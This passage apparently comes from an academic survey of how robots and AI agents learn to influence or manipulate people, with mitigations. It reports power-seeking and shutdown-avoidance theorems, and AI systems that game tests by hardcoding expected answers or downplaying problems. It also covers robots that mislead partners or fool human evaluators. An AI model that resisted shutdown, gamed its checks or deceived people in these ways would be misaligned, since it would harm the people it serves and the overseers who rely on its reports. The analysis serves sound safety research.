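The corridor calculation starts from a known reward. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is more ambitious, as it is meant to predict what agents will do when their goals are unknown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some means are useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many of these means are forms of power.

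Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They measure the power an agent has in a situation s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average over rewards R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V_R(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s if its reward is R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as g approaches 1.

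Suppose each situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one situation forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose to stay where it is or move permanently to one other situation has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that an action that leaves an agent more options than another is optimal at least as often, counting every way of swapping rewards between situations. They assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can fully observe it and follows an optimal policy, and that the futures open after the first action include a copy of those open after the second.

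*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four.

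Shutdown resembles death in this example, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown. A robot that stopped people from switching it off would be influencing them in the sense used here. But the theorem doesn't describe how people respond. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

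### From optimal policies to trained ones

Real training rarely produces an optimal policy, and the policy it does produce may not aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to look for rubbish without learning to seize the button that delivers the reward. Proofs that a learner will find the best policy assume that it explores far more than a real robot could. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. The writer Gwern disputes its conclusion for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

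This objection is weak for the robot cars, because their planners searched for high reward at every step. A learned policy can also influence people without aiming at reward, if training strengthened the actions that drew useful responses. The objection matters more when predicting how a robot will behave with new partners, because training can leave it with a habit that worked on one opponent and fails on the next. This may have happened with the full air hockey policy.

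Turner and Tadepalli show that the power-seeking result does not require optimal behaviour. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if, whenever its settings lead to one outcome, swapping some of those settings leads to another. If n distinct swaps do this, at least n times as many settings favour the other outcome. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that maximises the value of its final outcome is retargetable, but one that always heads for the ghost is not.

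*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the different goals that are compatible with an agent's training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level could learn to reach either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, in a new situation, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals, where n is the number of suitable states that the agent could keep revisiting. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of the goals.

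The proof assumes that the agent picks one of these goals at random, has a long horizon and cannot return to any situation from its training. Random choice is the hardest assumption to accept, because training may favour some compatible goals over others, possibly the wrong ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with unwanted goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals.

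Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from the number of states available to it. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most rewards would then favour going there. If agents would really do so, designers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

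Thorstad also objects that swapping an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if we swapped the two values. But that doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out that way, because upbringing doesn't instil values at random, and neither does training.

Tarsney defends a narrower version of the thesis, that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the result often can't be used to predict the agent's choice. Tarsney expects the result to be more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

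The argument about influence does not depend on this dispute because it takes the reward as given. We can work out that the corridor robot gains by holding its ground without counting possible goals. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the corridor result whether a robot with some other goal would seek power.

### Steering a partner and seeking influence

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses "influence" in a broader sense. It suggests that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These patterns could come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a related possibility, an AI that wants to be selected for deployment as an end in itself, even if this means giving up reward.

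The robots and agents described so far steer a particular partner because doing so helps with a particular task. The Overcooked agent, for instance, blocked the way to the onions only while its partner was heading for them. An agent seeking influence in Christiano's sense would have a reason to keep any influence it gained and extend it to other tasks. None of the experiments found an agent doing this.

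Some current behaviour lies between the two. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program or downplaying problems. It describes this behaviour as still "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a general drive to perform well in training and evaluation. The hand that only appeared to grasp an object also scored well without doing the task, but nothing suggests it had any aim beyond that task.

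### What "not programmed in" can mean

Researchers often say that they did not program a robot to influence people. How much that tells us depends partly on what the reward contained. A four-step scale runs from rewards that request influence openly to rewards that the robot and the person share:

1. *Influence rewarded:* the reward has a term for affecting other agents, for what they believe about the robot, or for what their reactions reveal.
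2. *Behaviour rewarded:* the reward depends directly on something the person does, such as slowing down or giving approval.
3. *Task only:* the reward covers the robot's own task.
4. *Shared reward:* the robot and the person have the same reward.

| Step | Case | What earned reward | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple-picking agents | Apples and changes in others' actions | Software agents |
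| 1 | Merging car that balanced influence and trust | Driving, trust and not seeming easy to exploit | People |
| 1 | Car that nudged drivers to test them | Driving and learning the driver's type | People |
| 1 | Drone that kept people guessing | Forward speed and people's uncertainty | People |
| 1 | Robots that made people reveal their goals | Task progress and information | Simulated people and a researcher |
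| 1 | Agent in three-player Overcooked | Soups and prompting useful moves | People |
| 1 | Some agents in the virtual corridor game | Included influence | People |
| 2 | Car that slowed or redirected drivers | Driving and a chosen change in the person's driving | People |
| 2 | Car that met the same drivers repeatedly | The person's low speed and no collisions | People |
| 2 | Robot that kept its partner's habits steady | Its task and an unchanged partner | Scripted programs |
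| 2 | Pendulum robot | User involvement | People |
| 2 | Tower-matching arm | Matches and the person's choice of one block | People |
| 2 | Overcooked agent with a delivery bonus | Soups, double if the person delivered them | People |
| 2 | Hand in front of the camera | A person's choice between clips | People |
| 2 | Chatbots and a coding model | Users' reactions | Simulated users and people |
| 3 | Corridor robot | Getting down the corridor | Invented person |
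| 3 | Car that merged ahead | Reaching its destination quickly | Simulated driver |
| 3 | Car that tailgated | Its own driving and lane | Simulated driver |
| 3 | Car that moved drivers out of its way | Passing without a crash | Simulated drivers |
| 3 | Drone without the uncertainty term | Forward speed and no collisions | People |
| 3 | Robot that trapped a target | Being near the target | Scripted target |
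| 3 | Air hockey arm | Blocks, with a bonus on the left | Scripted robot |
| 3 | Plate-carrying and table-pushing robots | The task, minus the robot's own effort | Simulated people |
| 3 | Cars that stopped with a fixed probability | The car's own payoff | People |
| 3 | Robot that played tag | Being near the person's hiding place | People |
| 3 | Overcooked agent with a tomato bonus | Soups, double if all tomato | People |
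| 3 | Agents that shaped other learners | Payoffs in the game | Software agents |
| 3 | Two linked agents | Control over their own futures | Software agents |
| 4 | Arm that cleared a table | Team score | People, but only simulated ones for deliberate failures |
| 4 | Robots that hid their abilities | Team score | People |
| 4 | Assistant that hid information | The person's own reward | Mathematical model |

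Influence is emergent in the strict sense only when the reward covers just the task or is shared. Most partners in the task-only cases were programs. Among the exceptions, the plain drone struggled to keep the right of way, and researchers set the cars' stopping probabilities.

Approval is hard to classify. Developers use it to measure the quality of the work, so they would not say they are rewarding a change in the person, but the reward still depends directly on what the person does.

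Even a shared reward can give a robot a reason to change what a person does, as it did for the arm that dropped bottles on purpose. The Overcooked agent with the tomato bonus also played for a team score, but the table lists it under task because its partners were not knowingly pursuing the same reward.

Designers can also put influence in places other than the reward. LOLA, the learning method that anticipates another agent's next update, has a term for influence in its learning rule. Researchers wrote the pendulum robot's misleading pushes by hand and added deliberate failure to the arm's list of actions. The Overcooked agent that blocked the onions learned from recordings in which an informed player had a reason to steer the other.

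## When influence by a robot counts as manipulation

Knowing what a robot was rewarded for is not enough to determine whether its influence was wrong. People constantly influence each other by asking, arguing, flattering and nagging, and most of this does little harm. *Manipulation* usually means influence that is objectionable without amounting to force, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes it objectionable. Some of the robots described so far are therefore manipulative under some definitions but not others.

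### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for ways to describe manipulation by systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. They found that earlier definitions draw on four features:

- *Incentive:* the system earns more reward in training if it changes a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or state of mind.
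- *Intent:* it makes sense to describe the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- *Covertness:* the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm:* the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine these into a final definition, because each has problems. A system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it. Judging harm requires estimating what would have happened without the system, which is difficult because people also change their minds for other reasons. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But under that rule, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises would be manipulative, because its purpose is to change what students know.

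Carroll and colleagues consider covertness the most likely requirement for manipulation. People who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. It is harder to say exactly what people must be unaware of. For example, a driver can see a car cutting in without knowing that the car planned around their reaction. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which both the system's objective and its influence must be hidden from the user.

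### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have mostly studied manipulation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts their accounts into three main groups.

One group of theorists holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. In an influential version of this view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the target usually knows what is going on.

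On accounts based on trickery, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt, or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense. Nagging is hard to explain as manipulation on these accounts too, because a nag need not mislead anyone.

Accounts based on pressure handle nagging better. They place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. For example, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause upset, and the patient, though not convinced, takes it to avoid the upset.

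In *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper on robots that adapt to individual users, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers, rather than what those people would want on reflection. They think influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. To detect manipulation under this definition, a researcher needs to know what the person wanted as well as whether the robot changed their behaviour.

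### Five robots compared

| Case | Incentive to influence | Planned around the person's response | Hidden from the person | Person worse off | Person misled | Whose interests it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that merges ahead | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Slightly | No | The car's |
| Robot that carries one plate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The robot's |
| Robot that pushes the table the wrong way | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably not | Both |
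| Teammate that hides its abilities | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Not on average | Left uncertain | Both |
| Hand that blocks the camera | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, the developers got no grasp | Yes | Only the hand's reward |

The plate carrier is the clearest case of manipulation. It gives the person a false impression of how hard carrying is, and the person loses half their points. But the influence is less hidden from a person who allows for bluffing, because they know the robot might be misleading them, even if they don't know whether it is.

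The merging car fits the definition of coercion better than that of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues follow the philosopher Allen Wood, who holds that coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. A driver who finds a car in the gap can brake or crash, and braking is the right decision. The driver has no false belief, and the car's aim is obvious. Some philosophers would still call this manipulation of the driver's situation rather than their mind. Others, including Claudia Mills, reserve the word for influence on what goes on inside someone's head, but the car is equally dangerous under either definition.

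The definitions differ most on the table pusher. Its first push covertly changed the person's estimate of how costly pushing was for the robot, so it counts as manipulation if hidden influence is enough. But the estimate became more accurate and both sides ended up better off, so the push probably does not count as manipulation under accounts based on trickery or on the robot's interests. Many philosophers think that manipulation can benefit its target and still be wrong to some degree, which allows a middle position. On that view, the push was acceptable for a robot that could not speak, but a robot that could say "pushing is costly for me" ought to do so.

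Whether the opaque teammate harmed people depends on the comparison used. Hiding its abilities raised the team's average score, but a person paired with a capable robot could have scored more with tall blocks. The robot withheld the truth about its abilities without causing a false belief. It served the person's interests on average but was not transparent, so it meets only part of the standard that Andriella and colleagues set.

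The hand misled the person judging the clips, apparently without any plan to do so. A definition of manipulation that requires intent would probably exclude this case, though the person was just as wrong about what they saw as if the hand had planned it. Carroll and colleagues describe a closely related problem, *feedback tampering*, in which a system gets a user to give feedback that raises the system's reward without making the user better off.

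All five influenced people through the sensible conclusions those people drew from what they could see, so none bypassed their reasoning in the strict sense. This supports Massimo Renzo's account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which a manipulator exploits people's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against them.

Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on context. Feints and misdirection are part of many games, and people who agree to play can expect them. The robot that steered people around the circle in a game of tag did what any good opponent would do. If a delivery robot learned to steer passers-by in the same way, this defense would not apply, because they have not agreed to a game.

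### Can a robot manipulate without intentions?

Under many definitions, a manipulator must intend to influence someone, or even to lead them astray. Some therefore object that a robot cannot manipulate people, because it only carries out a calculation and intends nothing.

The objection relies on a stricter standard than we usually apply to people. Small children can be manipulative before they can form complicated plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Kate Manne, in which a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and it seems reasonable to call her gift-giving manipulative even though she doesn't consciously want to cause guilt.

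One reply is that a robot can have intent in a functional sense, whatever we think about its inner life. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The plate-carrying robot meets all four conditions. It could have carried two plates, it can observe who fetches the rest, its model predicts that the person will take over, and it earns more reward when they do.

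The hand does not clearly meet the criteria for manipulation. It had no model of the person watching and could observe only the reward that followed, not what the person believed. The air hockey arm is harder to classify, because it learned to predict its opponent's next aim but picked its moves with a trained policy instead of comparing plans. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish what a system predicts when its knowledge of the world is encoded in a neural network.

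Another approach they describe is to check whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A planner such as the corridor robot clearly would. A fixed policy might not change until someone retrained it, but retraining can produce new forms of influence even without planning, as it did with the booking chatbot.

Another reply attributes the intent, or at least the fault, to the designers. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent does not excuse the people who built it. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by wanting a certain result and not caring how they get it. Some engineering decisions fit this description. For example, a designer who gives a household robot a small effort penalty to save its battery does not want it to mislead anyone, but may never check whether it does.

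Michael Klenk goes further and defines manipulation as influencing people without regard to whether the method shows them good reasons to respond. Most reward-maximising planners would qualify, because their calculations don't include whether the person's response is well founded. But this definition is too broad. The planning of the arm that cleared a table left this out both when the arm truthfully showed people that it was reliable and when it faked failures in simulation, but only the faked failures seem manipulative.

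One could also define manipulation by its effects alone, regardless of intent. People need protection from harmful false beliefs whether or not anything planned them. Carroll and colleagues object that a purely effect-based definition would include accidents, such as a robot misleading someone once while trying random actions. Requiring a repeated pattern would exclude most of these accidents. This seems a better test for emergent influence than the robot's intent, because training produces patterns that an observer can check for.

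### Steering people for their own good

Some designers want robots to influence people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term *nudge* for a subtle attempt to change behaviour without laws or regulations. One of their examples is a cash machine that returns the card before the money, which makes customers less likely to leave the card behind. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin consider companion robots that could nudge their owners with words, posture, distance or touch.

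People forget things, get distracted and take serious risks, so a robot that reminds them to take their medicine could do a lot of good. Borenstein and Arkin point out that owners could choose which nudges to allow, which is more control than anyone has over a human friend. Owners could also switch the robot off. Defenders of nudges add that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. A robot likewise has to stand somewhere and say things in some order. But this does not make every kind of influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison of a packed train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other but are still not entitled to push a rival out of the door.

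The main objection is that deliberately steering a competent adult fails to respect their ability to decide for themselves, even when the motive is kind. A practical worry is that people will use methods developed for reminders to sell things or win votes. A robot's disapproval could also backfire, since someone whose robot keeps asking them not to smoke may avoid the robot.

Borenstein and Arkin focus mainly on a harder case, in which the robot steers its owner for somebody else's benefit. In one example, a robot taps a parent who is working, to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for hours. This might make the child less lonely, but the parent might feel accused of neglect. Designers would also have to decide what counts as better behaviour, and ethical theories give conflicting answers.

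Borenstein and Arkin compare three designs for robots that nudge their owners. With *opt in*, the robot nudges only in ways the owner has selected. With *opt out*, it nudges by default until the owner changes the setting, which takes advantage of people's tendency to leave settings alone. With *no way out*, the owner cannot turn the nudging off, as with speed limiters in some cars. Borenstein and Arkin do not recommend one design for every case, though they associate opting in with respect for the owner's autonomy.

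None of these designs fits emergent influence, because a setting can only control behaviour that somebody has identified. The owner of the plate-carrying robot would not find a setting for pretending that carrying is hard. Borenstein and Arkin assume that a designer encodes the nudge, and most of their safeguards depend on that assumption.

When designers do know about the influence, people can sometimes agree to it in advance. A stroke patient might accept a rehabilitation robot that occasionally holds back its help so the patient has to try harder. The patient wouldn't know each time whether the robot was holding back, but they would know the method and share the goal. This would come close to meeting the conditions Andriella and colleagues set, provided the patient could stop at any time.

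### Risks that come with a body

Robots can take up space, block a route or touch someone, and people may have to respond before they have had time to think. A driver cannot ignore a car moving into the lane, whereas a chatbot's user can close the window. Borenstein and Arkin warn that even a tap on the shoulder could seem threatening or accidentally injure someone. The experiments with cars and drones confirm that a robot's movements can pressure people, although most of the driving took place in simulators.

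People may also trust a robot more than they should. Andriella and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether a physical body makes people trust a robot more. In healthcare studies, people trusted physical robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions. Other studies found no significant difference in trust between a robot and an on-screen version, or between a robot and a smart speaker.

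Andriella and colleagues worry most about robots that act as tutors, therapists or carers, because people expect expertise in those roles and may question the robot least where its influence is strongest. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on how people treat roles in general, not on a measured effect of learned manipulation. The trusting person in the plate example shows how a robot could exploit someone who does not question it.

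Repeated contact gives a robot more chances to learn what works on a particular person. In one study that found no overall difference in trust, people trusted the robot more as the sessions went on. Yet drivers who kept meeting the same robot car became harder to influence. They could see that it was slowing them down, whereas someone living with a companion robot may enjoy its company and have no obvious loss. Andriella and colleagues mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot seal. This is evidence of attachment rather than manipulation, but someone that attached to a robot would find it hard to turn down its suggestions.

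Many of the people a robot influences never agreed to deal with it. An owner can read the manual and choose the settings, but other drivers, pedestrians and visitors cannot, and they may not know that the robot adapts to them. Telling the owner how a car influences people does not help a cyclist whom the car has learned to crowd. The cyclist may only be able to avoid this by leaving the road.

Responsibility can then be difficult to assign. One team may write the reward, another may choose the horizon, a supplier may provide the model of human behaviour, and the company operating the robot may never have seen any of it. The professional codes that Borenstein and Arkin examined were often too general to help, and had no specific guidance on whether manipulating a user's behaviour was acceptable. Still, "nobody chose it" is a weak defence when a company trains a robot around people and stands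 to gain from how they respond. The incentive is often visible before training, and the company can look for it more easily than the person being steered can.

### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

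1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must noticeably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

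There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The ban can cover emergent influence because a distorting effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. The European Commission also says that the system itself may have a manipulative objective that no one programmed in. Its examples closely match the cases described so far. A system trained on human feedback may learn manipulative techniques because they win approval. A system may also learn to deceive, for instance through reinforcement learning, because deception improves its performance on its task.

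The Commission interprets "purposefully" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. It excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. This makes emergent influence somewhat difficult to classify, because in everyday language it is incidental, a by-product of pursuing some other goal. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more usefully distinguishes manipulation that happens by chance from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome. Influence that training has reinforced is a systematic pattern. The Commission's own examples of learned manipulation also make more sense on that reading.

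The harm threshold is the larger obstacle for most of the robots described here. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Carrying two extra plates would not qualify as significant harm. A few seconds' delay caused by a merging car probably wouldn't either, even if a fleet did it to millions of drivers, because the Commission says the effect on individuals must be significant in every case.

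A crash would meet the ban's harm requirement, but the merging car would probably still fall outside it, because the other driver can see what is happening and makes an informed decision to brake. The Act's recitals also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a lawyer could argue that the ban applies. Road traffic law seems better suited to a car that forces others to brake.

A care robot could meet all the conditions. Suppose it is rewarded for finishing its medication round quickly, and learns that residents send it away sooner if it describes their tablets as optional. Nobody asked it to mislead them, and it is not rewarded for what they believe. But its words are misleading and change what residents decide, and someone who stops taking heart medication could die. The company could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is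 higher.

Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. An authority would need evidence that the robot's words were likely to change residents' decisions, although it could act before anyone was hurt. If the company had never tested how residents responded to the robot, it would struggle to show that it had taken suitable precautions.

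## Ways to limit unwanted influence, and what they cost

The simplest precaution against a robot that learns to steer people is *myopic training*, which counts only the reward from the current interaction. With a discount factor of 0, the corridor robot gives way every day. Similarly, the air hockey robot trained on one shot at a time did not change where its opponent aimed. Designers do not have to foresee the unwanted behaviour or recognise it when it appears.

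Myopic training also removes the incentive for influence that people would welcome. If a robot trained this way builds towers with the same person every day, it has no reason to accept a slow first day while the two of them settle on who fetches which blocks. A myopic rehabilitation robot has no reason to hold back its help so that the patient is stronger next week.

A robot with a short planning horizon still gains from influence that benefits it immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users trust its recommendations less later. A system that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A robot car can gain from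 cutting in even if it plans only a few seconds ahead.

### An outer loop can bring the incentive back

Making a system myopic is also harder than it looks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
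| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so a myopic agent, which counts only the current reward, should defect. Myopic learners trained on their own almost always defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Habitual cooperators tend to score 0 at each comparison and habitual defectors tend to score −0.5, so the cooperators spread. No single learner is trained to look ahead, but the replacement step copies those whose earlier actions led to higher scores.

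A company could create such a loop without meaning to. Suppose it trains ten myopic corridor robots, runs them for a month and keeps the one that scored highest. A robot that occasionally blocks the way by mistake will have taught people to wait, so it will probably be the one the company keeps.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it mostly sees cooperation earn 0, while an agent that usually defects mostly sees defection earn −0.5. The agent's estimates therefore mix the value of an action with the value of the situation its habit has created.

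Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This brought cooperation in the game close to its level without the outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. So an algorithm that passes a small test can still fail in a more complicated setting.

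### Approval in place of foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of the planning that myopic training loses. Their agent maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happens afterwards.

A robot trained this way can learn to recharge its battery, because the overseer understands why that helps. In the corridor, giving way earns 1 point plus the overseer's approval, and holding ground earns 0 points plus approval. The robot therefore gives way unless the overseer rates holding ground at least a point higher than giving way.

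In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera to score twice with the same kind of task, and the MONA agent did not.

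MONA does not prevent an agent from gaining reward through a single misleading action. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object would still have won approval under MONA if each video clip counted as one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They also found that schemes spanning several steps can return if approval depends on outcomes. This is a difficulty for robot companies because overseers want to see whether a plan worked.

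The agent also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify this loss.

### Leaving out reward that comes through the person

*Path-specific objectives* let a robot plan ahead but give it no credit for reward that arrives through a change in the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the word *delicate* for a part of the world that a robot should not use as a means to an end. It is hard to say what condition a delicate thing should be in, and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. In the corridor, designers could treat the person's habit as delicate:

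```
first-day choice ────────────────────► total reward
       │                                    ▲
       └───✕───► person's habit ────────────┘
```

The cross marks the arrow that the objective leaves out. The designers score each choice by calculating the robot's total reward with the person's habit set to what it would have been after a default action, here giving way. Under this scoring, at g = 0.9, holding ground once scores 9 instead of 27. Giving way still scores 10, so the robot gives way.

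Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing them then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, and it has no incentive to prevent the fall.

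Side effects therefore remain possible. A car with no incentive to make other drivers brake could still make them brake by merging clumsily. In a simulated recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The method makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless.

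Designers also need a causal model of the person. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot identify the necessary quantities once effects extend over more than one step, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. If everything the Overcooked agent's partner does counts, the agent gets no credit for leaving a plate where the partner can use it.

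### Penalising shifts in preferences

Another approach is to penalise the change itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on records of what users chose, which predicts how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then train the recommender on the sum of three scores for each item a user picks:

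- how much the user likes it now
- how much the user would have liked it with their original preferences
- how much the user would have liked it with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

A recommender that turns people into fans of something they used to dislike does well on current preferences and badly on the two baselines.

| Simulated recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
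|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Engagement fell by about 30% under the penalised recommender, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and was lower than under the myopic one. The penalised recommender was trained on the other two scores, so its gains on them show only that training worked, not that users would have been better off.

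In practice, designers would have to estimate preferences they cannot observe. When the researchers used the learned user model to train and evaluate recommenders, it ranked them correctly but overestimated the sum of the unpenalised recommender's three scores, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The users were simulated, and the researchers had made their preferences easy to exploit.

Choosing a baseline is harder for a robot than for a recommender, because random behaviour does little damage in a recommender but is dangerous in a car. Removing the robot doesn't work as a baseline in the corridor example, because the person would then have nothing to wait for. Using people's original preferences as the baseline would penalise a robot tutor whenever a pupil came to enjoy maths.

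### Which version of the person to satisfy

These difficulties raise the question of whose judgement should count when a system can change the person judging. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper studies this with *dynamic reward Markov decision processes*. An ordinary reward function gives each action one value, but in these models the value also depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

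In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them therefore does best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
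|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any influence that the person ends up endorsing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving the natural course, and unwanted influence can remain |
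| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no departure from the natural course | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still move the person away from that state |
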